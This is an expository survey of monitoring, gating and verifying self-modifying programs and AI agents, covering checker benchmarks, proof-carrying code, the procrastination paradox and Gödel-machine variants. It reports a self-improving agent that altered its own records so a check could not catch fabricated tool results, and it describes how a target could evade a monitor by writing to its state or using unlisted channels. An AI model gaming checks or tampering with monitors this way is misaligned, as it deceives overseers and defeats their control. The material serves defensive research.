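| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success means that the agent completed the task without breaking any of the procedural rules. The rate of safe success was already close to zero without a checker, so the checker cannot have caused the low figures. Sah and colleagues call the extra computation the "tax". The versions with checkers made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as those without.

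The 94% figure applies to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, yet nearly all of that model's successes there still included a violation. The system automatically accepted the last proposal after three rejections in a row, which let some violations through. But automatic acceptance occurred in only 28 episodes, only one of which succeeded. In the other unsafe successes, the checker must have approved the violation. This model's most common violation was inventing a customer detail, which a checker can easily miss if it reads only the text and does not trace where each detail came from.

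Im found no significant effect in 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench. These covered 90 airline and retail tasks, two agent models and four conditions, with three runs of each combination. Only one condition blocked anything. Of the other three, one had no gate, and two had a language model check each proposed change but eventually let the change through even if the checker kept rejecting it.

Im compared that condition with the ungated one on how often the agent changed the database when it should have changed nothing, and on how often it made a change exactly when the task called for one. None of the eight comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The result most favourable to the gate was for the weaker model's forbidden changes on airline tasks, where only the ungated agent made one in 11 pairs of runs and only the gated agent did in 4. The least favourable was for the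 stronger model on retail tasks, where 17 pairs went from right to wrong with the gate and 4 went from wrong to right.

### Why the results differ

In many airline tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request. If it tries to grant the request anyway, blocking the call leaves the database as the benchmark requires. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Reddy and colleagues' gated agents succeeded in all 16 runs of this task, while each ungated setup succeeded at most once. On AgentDojo, the user's request is legitimate, and a block often removes a step that the task needs. After FORGE refused a call, the agent still succeeded in 52 of 68 airline runs, but in only 36 of 151 ordinary AgentDojo runs under the more selective policy.

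A gate also adds little if the tools already reject forbidden requests, as the retail tools in τ²-bench do for many rules. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. Im's ungated agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8% of retail runs, so a retail gate had almost nothing to prevent.

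On the airline tasks, where there was something to prevent, the two studies differ mainly in how the gate reached its decision. Reddy and colleagues' gates read the database directly. Im's checker read a record of the conversation that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the order's status came at character 950 of a message, so the checker could not confirm it and rejected a valid change five times. In another, the record omitted the step in which the customer proved their identity.

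Im's gate also ended only 15 of its 540 runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment's measures do not cover whether a change had the right content, so they are not directly comparable with the benchmark's own success rate.

Weak agents limit what any gate can achieve. In Sah and colleagues' study, agents succeeded in 18.7% of episodes with a checker rejection but no reported tool error, compared with 21.3% of episodes with neither a rejection nor a reported tool error. The low success rates therefore mostly reflect the agents' own abilities. None of these studies ran exact gates and language-model checkers on the same agents and tasks, so it is still unknown how much of the difference comes from the checker's accuracy.

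## Monitoring a program that replaces its own code

The agents in these experiments did not rewrite themselves during a run. The target in the running example can, so its monitor may have to handle a version written after the monitor was designed. The monitor can still enforce safety after such a change under three conditions. Expectations about what the target will achieve do not carry over to the new version, although a gate on the install event can restore some of them.

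### Why soundness carries over to a new version

The soundness proofs for truncation automata and edit automata cover every conceivable sequence of actions, including sequences that no existing program would produce, and they use no facts about the target's code. If version 1 installs version 2, the run is still a single trace:

pass(2), install(2), request(1), serve(1), install(3), …

Version 1 installed version 2, and version 2 now tries to install version 3. The monitor for the tested-install rule still has only version 2 in its set of tested versions, so it stops version 2, just as it would have stopped version 1 if it had tried the same thing.

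Self-modification doesn't create a new kind of program, because ordinary code can simulate self-modifying code. Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, cite this classical result for a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For example, an interpreter whose own text never changes can store the program's current version as data. Hamlen and colleagues note that the programs in their model can simulate one another, which is equivalent to generating code at run time, so their results already cover targets that rewrite themselves. Such targets are still harder to predict, because the interpreter's text gives little information about which versions it will run.

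### Three conditions

The argument assumes that

- the monitor sees every relevant action before it takes effect,
- the target cannot alter the monitor, and
- the monitor's list of actions still covers everything the new version can do.

A theorem for AI agents that acquire new tools and instructions, from Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, has similar conditions. Let B be a fixed ceiling on the agent's permissions and A the permissions currently active. For an action a in state S, let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor has verified as requested, and Eff(S, a) the effects that the action really has. Then no change to the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling, because

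Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ A ⊆ B

The monitor enforces the second and third inclusions, but the first is an assumption that an update can make false. In one example, a program that runs tests locally is replaced by one that also reports to a remote server. If the monitor still classifies the action as "run the tests", it misses the network transmission.

Whether the first condition holds depends on where the monitor is. Schneider's prototypes inserted the monitor's checks into the target's own code. If version 2 lacks those checks, the monitor is gone when it starts, so the installer has to insert them into every new version. A monitor in the operating system doesn't have this problem.

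Schneider's second condition is that the target cannot write to the monitor's state or transition rules. A version that could add 3 to the set of tested versions could install version 3 without tests, and the monitor would detect no violation. The same is true of a version that could edit the tests or produce pass(3) itself. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) lets an agent revise its own instructions but keeps the evaluator, the gate and the record of accepted revisions out of its reach. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte and scores solutions in a separate sandbox. The main remaining risk was in the operator's own work, where two verifiers were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

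A target's own checks are a poor substitute for a separate monitor, even when nobody tampers with them. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five kinds of task, improve them, and add checks to report failures. When the environment changed, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of the five kinds of task. A monitor built from records of normal runs caught most of the failures in three kinds of task. The strongest agent wrote much better checks after being told that it would be called back to make repairs only if the checks reported a failure.

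### A new way to send messages

The third condition is the easiest to break by accident. Take Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, and suppose that version 1 can send messages only by email. The monitor's definition of Send covers email and nothing else. Version 2 adds a feature that creates calendar invitations, which can carry text to people outside the organisation. If version 2 attempts

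FileRead, CreateInvitation

the monitor classes the second action as "any other step" and lets it through. The trace satisfies the formal property, but the contents of the file may have left the organisation. The theorem has not failed, since it concerns only the actions that somebody defined.

One remedy is to block every action that isn't on an approved list. Version 2 then couldn't create invitations until the owner had classified them. Another is to monitor at a lower level, where email and invitations both become network traffic. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the input and output of the machine the agent runs on, and contrasts this with monitors that observe only the tool calls an agent declares. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly lets an agent's tools change but checks permissions at the fixed basic operations beneath them.

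A low-level monitor can easily block all outgoing traffic after a file has been read. A rule about serve(7) is harder to monitor, because the monitor would have to recognise which outgoing bytes answer request 7, and version 2 may format its answers differently. An owner may therefore need low-level monitoring for prohibitions, and a higher-level interface that no version is allowed to bypass for rules about service.

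These conditions are engineering requirements, and no theorem guarantees that they will continue to hold. *Hyperagents* (2026), which presents a system that modifies how it improves itself, warns that safeguards such as sandboxing may become strained or infeasible as such systems grow more capable.

### What lapses when a new version starts

Some monitors can enforce more properties by using facts about the target's code. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call a setting nonuniform if the target can produce only some of the conceivable traces and the monitor can rely on this.

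For example, suppose an analysis has shown that version 1 always answers a request before doing anything else. A stopping monitor can then enforce the tested-install rule and the every-request-served rule together, although their conjunction is not a safety property. The monitor lets each request through because version 1 will answer it. If version 1 attempts an untested install, no request is waiting, so the monitor can halt it without breaking the every-request-served rule.

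After install(2), the monitor can no longer rely on this fact. Version 2 might accept request(8) and then halt, or attempt an untested install while request(8) is waiting, which again leaves the monitor unable to keep both rules.

A monitor could also rely on the fact that every execution of version 1 finishes with an action called end. If it can withhold actions, it could wait for end, check the whole run and release it if it was valid. But if version 2 never performs end, the monitor withholds everything, including runs that its owner would have accepted. Outdated facts can make a monitor either miss violations or suppress good behaviour. To avoid both errors, the monitor has to attach each fact to the version it describes and discard it at the install event.

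Replacing the code also affects pending requests. If request(7) arrives just before install(2), the proof that version 1 would have answered it does not guarantee an answer, because version 1 is no longer running. Version 2 may not even receive the queue that holds request(7).

The ten-second rule is easier to enforce if a separate fallback server answers late requests, provided that the target's updates cannot also replace that server. A liveness shield is less dependable, because if version 2 has no action that continues the migration, the shield has no suitable action to choose.

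### The install event as a gated action

All these changes happen at install(v), so a monitor that can prevent that action can impose conditions on it, such as the tested-install rule. Such a monitor needs a definition of what counts as an installation and a way to determine which code it has approved.

An agent's behaviour can change without any new program code. *Ouroboros* (2026), a report on a coding agent that develops itself, lists prompts, tests, tools and review rules among the parts that need protection. It also warns that an agent able to choose its own language model could switch to a more capable or less constrained one by changing an ordinary setting. Zhang and Zhang add that a tool may keep its name but start calling different remote software. If such changes produce no install(v) action, the gate never checks them.

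The code that goes into use must also be the code that passed the tests. Otherwise the target could submit one version for testing and edit it afterwards. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for self-extending agents that handles this for build scripts by having a person approve a cryptographic hash of the exact files, so any later edit cancels the approval.

### Reading, watching and rewriting the new version

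An installation gate can examine the new version's code before it runs, which a monitor of single actions normally cannot do. Hamlen and colleagues compared monitoring, static analysis and rewriting. Before a program runs, static analysis examines it and accepts or rejects it, while rewriting modifies it.

Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies, those for which an algorithm can always determine whether a program complies. "Halts within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so the checker can run it for 100 steps on every input of that length. Even with only two possible symbols, there are about 10³⁰ such inputs, so a decidable policy may still be impractical to check. Static analysis can't enforce "eventually halts" because that policy is undecidable.

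For every program M, a rewriter R must produce a program R(M) that satisfies the policy and, if M already satisfied it, is equivalent to M. These two conditions resemble soundness and transparency, but they apply to programs instead of traces.

The "secret-file policy" shows what rewriting adds. A directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret, and a program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were absent. To detect a violation, a monitor would have to compare two executions that may be equivalent without matching step by step, so it might wait forever. A rewriter can change the program so that directory listings omit the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before and the others become compliant, so the rewriter never has to determine which kind it was given. Monitors that can change the results of actions, such as those of Ligatti and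 Reddy, can filter the listing in the same way. The limit applies to monitors that must recognise a violation before they intervene.

Rewriting can't enforce every policy either. One example is the policy that a program must halt on at least one input, where programs count as equivalent if they halt on the same inputs. Suppose a rewriter R could enforce this policy. For any program M, we can build a program M′ that takes a number i and an input x and runs M on x for up to i steps. M′ halts if M halts within those steps and loops forever otherwise.

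The rewritten program R(M′) must halt on some input, and a systematic search will find one, say (j, y). The procedure then runs M on y for j steps. If M halts within j steps, it halts on at least one input. If it doesn't, M′ loops on (j, y) while R(M′) halts, so the two are not equivalent. M′ must then have violated the policy, which means that M halts on no input. This procedure would decide whether any given program halts on at least one input, which is impossible, so the rewriter R cannot exist.

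| Policy | Static analysis | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file were absent | No | No | Yes |
| Halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

The first row has a yes under monitoring because Hamlen and colleagues let a monitor read the program's text, so the monitor can run the whole static analysis at the program's first event. In the running example, the corresponding event is install(v).

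### Turning a liveness demand into a safety rule

The owner wants to install only versions that serve every request. No algorithm can decide this from the code of an arbitrary version, but an algorithm can check a proof that comes with the version. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this approach, called proof-carrying code, in 1996. The producer of a program must find the proof, which is difficult, but the recipient needs only a simple checker that always finishes. Hamlen and colleagues observe that some policies that are undecidable for code alone are decidable for pairs of code and proof.

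Let accept(v) be the event in which the checker accepts a certificate that version v serves every request. The new rule is

*no install(v) before accept(v)*

This is a safety property for the same reason the tested-install rule is. A stopping monitor can therefore enforce it, even though the certificate proves a liveness property.

This may seem to contradict the earlier result that every safety property stricter than the every-request-served rule forbids all requests. But the new rule is not stricter in that sense. The trace

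accept(2), install(2), request(8)

satisfies the new rule and leaves request 8 unanswered. The monitor cannot rule out this trace as a complete run. The certificate does, by proving that version 2 never stops there. In the terms used above, the setting is nonuniform again. Facts about version 1 lapse at the install event, and the certificate supplies new ones about version 2. Schneider's theorem still holds because it concerns monitors that have no such information about future steps.

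Some systems already check certificates before loading code. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker inside the Linux kernel for small programs that users load into the kernel. An attacker may submit any certificate, but the checker accepts only those that establish the required logical condition. The checker's designers proved its logic correct in the proof language Lean. These certificates help show that a program is safe to load, but they do not show that it will achieve a goal.

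The *L3M* system checks agents' new tools in a similar way. An agent writes a tool as a Lean program, whose type lists the kinds of access it needs. The system refuses any tool that uses undeclared access, and a tool can never use more access than the agent already has. The check also excludes recursive functions labeled "partial", which Lean accepts without a proof that they terminate. An admitted tool's own recursion therefore has to end, though an outside service that it calls may never reply. Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of the individual checks, but they argue, without proving, that the checks together confine a malicious program. They also state that the system does not show that a patch is correct.

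### A certificate based on a termination measure

A common way to prove that something eventually happens is to find a termination measure, a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. Suppose version 2 keeps requests in a queue, answers them in order of arrival and needs at most five steps of work for each. For a waiting request n, let k be the number of requests ahead of it and r the number of steps left on the request at the front. Define

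m = 5k + r

If request 7 has three requests ahead of it and the one at the front needs two more steps, m is 17. The certificate has to establish four facts:

- m is a positive whole number for as long as request n is waiting.
- Each step of work lowers m by at least 1 or answers request n.
- A new arrival does not raise m.
- Version 2 keeps taking steps of work while any request is waiting.

An ordinary step lowers r by 1. When version 2 finishes the front request, k falls by 1 and r goes from 1 to at most 5, so m falls from 5k + 1 to at most 5(k − 1) + 5 = 5k. New requests join the back of the queue and change neither k nor r. A positive whole number cannot keep falling forever, so version 2 must eventually answer request n. It answers request 7 within 17 steps. The checker verifies a finite argument about each kind of step in the code, so it doesn't have to examine every possible queue.

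If version 2 put urgent requests at the front of the queue, the third fact would be false, because every urgent arrival would increase k. The certificate would then fail, as it should, because a steady stream of urgent requests could keep request 7 waiting forever.

The proof works without the limit of five steps per request, as long as the work for each request is finite, even if the amount is unknown until the work begins. The pair (k, r) can then be the measure, with k compared first. Each step either lowers r, or lowers k and resets r to some finite number. The sequence must end, because k can fall only finitely many times and r can fall only finitely many times in between. Since nobody can know in advance how long request 7 will wait, no deadline could replace the "eventually" that this certificate proves.

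The certificate must also cover requests that version 2 inherits, so it has to hold for every queue that version 1 might hand over, not just an empty one. It applies only while version 2 is running, so it cannot rule out a series of updates that each interrupt the work before it is finished.

### What the certificate costs and what it leaves out

The gate refuses any version without a proof, however good the version is. Better tools for finding proofs let more good versions through, but every sound checker still refuses some correct ones. Suppose requests and answers are whole numbers, and a checker is sound, meaning it accepts certificates only for versions that answer every request. A search through all possible certificates can list every certified version. A program D can then answer request n by running the nth certified version on n and adding 1 to its answer. D answers every request,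 but its answer to request n always differs from that of the nth certified version. D is therefore not on the list, so it has no certificate.

A certificate also covers only the environment that its proof describes. The queue proof assumes that each step of work finishes. If a step queries a database that never replies, that assumption is false and m stays at 17 forever, even though the proof contains no error.

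*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a change in the environment can invalidate an earlier approval of a program. In its experiments, language models repeatedly edited programs that had to check permissions before acting. Some edited programs saved time by storing each permission and checking it again only when a local version number changed. These programs passed all the initial tests. When the researchers then allowed permissions to be revoked elsewhere without changing that number, the programs continued to act after their permission had been revoked.

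In 22 of 48 runs, selecting programs by their old test scores kept an unsafe program in use, although a correct one was available each time. After the researchers refreshed the scores, all 48 runs used programs that passed the updated tests, though three still acted unsafely on separately written tests. These approvals were based on tests, but a formal proof that assumed the old permission rules would have become outdated in the same way, so an owner needs to recheck the running version whenever those assumptions change.

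A gate that only refuses new versions leaves the current one in place, even if it is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues compared two responses in 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements failed their tests. Going back to the original program, which was still correct, restored safety in all 14, whereas keeping the current program left it unsafe. Where a different rule change had made every earlier program incorrect, they paused execution until a new program passed.

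Pausing works for the rule that installs must be tested, but not for the rule that every request must be served, because requests go unanswered during a pause. To keep answering them, the owner needs a fallback version whose certificate holds under current conditions and covers the requests already waiting.

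## Keeping a goal through successive versions: proofs, tests and endless postponement

A certificate can show, before the install event, that version 2 will answer every request while it runs. Owners usually also want the goal they gave version 1 to last through a long series of replacements, and "keeping the goal" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of keeping a goal

- Reaching an outcome: some version eventually completes the migration job.
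- Keeping up an expected score: each version does at least as well as the last, on average over the requests it might receive.
- Acting rightly in new situations: each version would do what the owner wants even in circumstances that have not arisen.

An outcome is the job-done rule again, so a monitor can confirm success but not failure while the target is running.

An expected score is an average over possible runs, so no single trace determines it, but we can estimate it from test results. If a version answers 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen requests correctly, its true success rate is between about 88% and 92%, with 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to that version and that mix of requests.

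A trace contains no direct evidence about situations that have not arisen. Suppose versions 2 and 3 behave identically unless the database fails, in which case version 2 saves the queue of requests and version 3 deletes it. Until the database fails, their traces can be the same, and a monitor that sees only those traces cannot distinguish the versions. Testers could simulate a failure, but only if they think of it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets the design goal that AI systems more capable than people should behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers".

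### The procrastination paradox

Successive versions can each have a good reason for what they do and still fail to reach even a simple outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem, the procrastination paradox, in 2013, and Fallenstein and Soares discussed it in a 2015 paper on self-improving agents.

An agent's goal is that somebody presses a button at some time, no matter when. The agent can press it now or leave it to a successor with the same goal. It reasons as follows:

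1. The successor will act only if it has proved that it or a later agent will press the button.
2. The successor's proofs are reliable, because it reasons in the same way as this agent.
3. The button will therefore get pressed whether or not this agent presses it.
4. This agent can leave the button alone.

The successor reasons in the same way, and so does every agent after it, so nobody presses the button.

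To find the error, let Aᵢ mean "agent i presses the button" and Bᵢ mean "agent i or a later agent presses it". Then

Bᵢ ⇔ Aᵢ ∨ Bᵢ₊₁

for every i. An agent that believes Bᵢ₊₁ can infer Bᵢ without pressing anything. If every agent believes every B while every A is false, no single equivalence exposes the mistake. Each belief rests on the next one, and the chain has no starting point.

The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that using probabilities does not remove the problem. In its model, agent i has to press the button if the probability of Bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and otherwise may do as it likes. If the probability of some Bᵢ were below 1, the probability of Bᵢ₊₁ would be too, so agent i would have to press. That would make Bᵢ certain, which is a contradiction. The agents must therefore assign probability 1 to every Bᵢ, which means that none of them has to press.

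In the running example, each version might leave the migration to a successor that will do it faster:

pass(2), install(2), pass(3), install(3), pass(4), install(4), …

Each install follows a passed test, and adding `done` to any prefix would complete the job. Every prefix is therefore acceptable and only the infinite trace breaks the job-done rule, so a stopping monitor never intervenes.

A certificate gate can fail in the same way. Suppose it accepts certificates for the claim "this version will complete the job or install another certified version". Every version in the trace above satisfies that claim.

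One commenter on the post objects that, in real life, versions could not keep leaving the button to their successors forever. That is true, and in a finite series the last version would have to press the button if it had information showing that it was the last. Real versions seldom have that information. In practice, the paradox produces a long delay. After fifty updates, the migration may still not have begun, even though the target has never broken the rule.

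### Too little trust and too much

An agent that does not trust its successors, and approves only changes it can prove safe, has trouble approving any successor that makes its own decisions. By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. The agent therefore cannot establish in general that a successor's proofs are reliable if the successor uses the same system. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

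According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent. Those that trust their future selves without such a reason tend to be consistent, but their beliefs can be false, and they may put off tasks forever.

*Vingean Reflection*, a report on a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists constructions that avoid both problems in the standard examples. One of them, model polymorphism, relies on the fact that an agent and its successor act at different times. Its drawback is that the agent trusts an exact copy of itself about later decisions but not about the one it faces now. If a copy has already proved that an action is safe in the same situation, the agent still has to repeat the proof. In most of the designs, the agent also cannot rely on a theorem that it proved earlier and wrote down.

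### Limits on handing over

Owners can avoid the paradox more simply by limiting how many times versions may pass the job on. For example, they could require the target to complete the job before it installs version 10. This is a safety property, and a stopping monitor can enforce it by blocking install(10) until done has appeared. The limit ends the series of replacements, but version 9 may still do nothing. If the job must be done by a certain date, the monitor needs a fallback program that can do the migration itself.

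Another remedy is to require a termination measure, like the one for the queue of requests, to decrease with each version. Suppose the migration has 40 work items left and each version must finish at least one before installing a successor. Then there can be at most 40 more versions. If each version is also certified to finish an item in finite time, the migration is certain to be completed.

The measure also blocks some useful updates. The owner could not replace a version with an urgent security flaw until it had finished an item. The owner could allow up to three installs at each number of items left, which would raise the limit to 120 versions before the job is done. The rule also assumes that the list of items never grows. If the 12 items remaining under version 5 turn out to be 15, the owner has to approve an exception, and repeated exceptions could again allow endless postponement.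 Versions may also finish the easy items first and leave the most important one until last.

A third remedy, mentioned in the post on reflective oracles, is to give late actions little effect on the total value. Suppose completing the job is worth 1 now and loses 10% of its value with each new version. Leaving it to the next version is then worth at most 0.9, so the current version should do it. But if each version could do the job 20% better than the last, waiting would be worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and every version would again have a reason to wait. The remedy therefore needs a limit on the improvement from one version to the next. It also works badly for goals such as keeping a service running indefinitely, because it gives the distant future almost no weight.

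### Proof before every change: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected sum of all future rewards. The search produces pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof. The machine executes a rewrite when it finds a proof of the "target theorem":

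u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code)

If the machine keeps its current code, it continues to search, so the utility of keeping that code already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber used this to prove that, if the axioms are consistent, each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

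The left-hand side covers the machine's whole future, including all later rewrites. If the utility function rewards completing a job, a rewrite that led to endless postponement would gain no utility from it, so the machine could not prove from true axioms that the rewrite was useful. But axioms can be consistent without being true. The Löbian obstacle also applies here, because to approve a change to its proof searcher, the machine has to reason about proofs it has not found yet, and it cannot simply assume that they will all be correct.

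The main limitation is that the machine makes no change unless it can prove the change is an improvement. Some proofs may be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time needed to change it. For some combinations of environment and utility function, no target theorem is provable. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people could not do much better. People could, however, try the change and see whether it helps.

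### Evidence instead of proof: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with benchmark results. They argue that proving the benefit of most changes is impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

Their system keeps an archive of coding agents. The archive starts with one agent, a fixed language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. Each round then has four steps:

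1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent examines logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks, starting with ten, and the more promising agents attempt more.

An agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

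Selecting agents by benchmark score can favour those that suit the benchmark over those that program better, so results on tasks outside the search are more informative. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the initial agent's 20.0%.

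Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line. This is a reason not to apply a strict acceptance rule to every experiment, but an owner could still apply one to the version that serves users. The owner could keep poor but promising versions in a sandbox and apply the rule only before installing a version.

In another experiment, the goal was to stop agents from making up the results of tool calls. One variant reached a perfect score after two modifications without solving the problem, by changing its own records so that the check could no longer detect made-up results. Another variant made real progress but scored lower. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents because this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the code.

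Requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with the same score as its utility function could adopt the same change with a valid proof that the score would rise. A measure can also diverge from the real goal without any visible cheating. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which the true score falls while the system optimises a substitute for it, even though the system never modifies its goals.

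The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the later *Hyperagents* made the modification procedure itself editable. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure for a whole clade, which is an agent and its descendants.

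### How errors add up over repeated tests

Even if the score measures the right thing, luck can make a worthless change look like an improvement. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of accepting a worthless change. If the target proposes 100 such changes and the tests are independent, the chance that it adopts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

and on average it adopts five.

Many self-improving agents use a much weaker test and keep any change that raises the score on a small set of tasks. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, measured the effect on small language models that revised their own instructions and were tested repeatedly on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the agents still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these did not help on fresh problems, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

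The proposed replacement works like a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the test ignores any problem that both solve or both fail. The stake starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does, and the change is accepted if the stake reaches 20. Eight problems in a row that only the new version solves are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as it does. But the 5% limit applies to each change separately, so over a long run the total risk can still grow towards 99.4%.

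### A shrinking error budget

To limit the total risk, the owner can make each test stricter than the last. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply this to self-improving systems. If δ is the total risk the owner will tolerate, the kth test may accept a worthless change with probability at most

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n limits add up to δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always less than δ. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below δ however many tests there are. With δ = 5%, the limit is 2.5% for the first test, about 0.83% for the second and about 0.0005% for the hundredth.

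Failed tests count toward k too, and a restart must not reset it. The guarantee also requires evidence for each candidate that is valid given everything that came before, a fixed utility function, and a verifier that the system cannot modify.

Stricter tests need more evidence, but the increase is moderate. Suppose the true gain is 5 percentage points and the owner wants an 80% chance of accepting it. About 7,200 paired trials are enough at a 5% limit, according to a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one simple test. About 18,200 are enough at the limit for the hundredth test, which is about 10,000 times stricter.

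In one experiment, a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. With a rule that relied on eight quick trials, it adopted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the shrinking budget, it adopted none and its final success rate was 77.7% rather than 75.8%, but it needed 8.9 times as many trials. It also adopted none with a fixed 5% limit on each confirmation test, which took slightly fewer trials than the shrinking budget.

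In four simulated settings with noisy results, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs had an error under the fixed limit, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the shrinking budget. But the shrinking budget rejected more useful changes, and final performance was lower in all four settings. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, not harmful ones, so an owner who mainly fears harm would gain little from it in such settings.

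If the evidence from each test can be only so strong, the budget may also stop the system from improving. Suppose no result can be more than C times as likely for a real improvement as for a worthless change. Then the probability of accepting the kth candidate is at most Cαₖ, however good the candidate is, so the expected total number of acceptances is at most Cδ. With C = 1,000 and δ = 5%, that is 50. To keep improving, the system would need larger tests over time.

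Small permitted losses can also add up. Wu and colleagues cite research by Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) on updates to medical software. If each new version only has to be "not much worse" than the last, performance can decline step by step, an effect known as bio-creep. Ten updates could each pass this comparison while losing one percentage point, for a total loss of ten points.

### Using the same tests again

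Fresh test tasks are often scarce, so developers reuse old ones. The results of earlier tests then influence which changes the system proposes next. As a result, the candidate versions gradually adapt to the particular tasks in the test set, and ordinary statistical tests no longer apply.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, solve this by giving the system only the decision after each round, such as "candidate 3 accepted" or "none accepted", and no scores. The test set can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions. There are finitely many possible sequences, and the method divides the error budget among all of them.

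For example, suppose there are eight candidates per round and the system has accepted two changes in the first nine rounds. There are 36 possible pairs of rounds for those changes and 8² choices of candidates, which gives 2,304 possible histories. With a total error budget of 5%, the method allows each candidate in round 10 an error probability of about 2 in a billion. A candidate can meet that standard only if its gain or the test set is large.

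Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that repeatedly modified a land-cover classifier. Over 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements. Their method accepted no such changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. Any improvements it missed therefore made little difference on this task, unlike in the simulations of Wu and colleagues.

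Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a fixed error budget into a coding agent that can modify only its harness (the code and instructions around its language model) and a small add-on to the model. The number of tasks solved, out of 52, rose from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. These gains came from all the agent's mechanisms together, including several that search for better answers, so they do not measure the effect of the budget alone. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable improvement of this kind can go.

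### The case for securing goals by design

An average score can rise while rare failures get worse. Suppose version 3 answers 92% of requests correctly and version 2 only 90%, but version 3 deletes a user's account once in a million requests. Version 3 would pass an acceptance test that compared only average scores. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of deletions is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a deletion. Even those trials would miss deletions that happened only in circumstances the tests did not include.

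Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with an automated search for a circuit that oscillates. The search found a design that used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced this solution. They argue that very capable systems would find many more such surprises, and that even extensive testing is insufficient when the stakes are high enough. Developers should also understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why the system will solve it.

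For self-improving systems, they add that a program cannot check a more capable successor by working out everything it would do, because a successor that the program could fully predict would not be more capable. The program has to rely on general reasons to trust the successor, and mistakes in those reasons can carry over to every later version.

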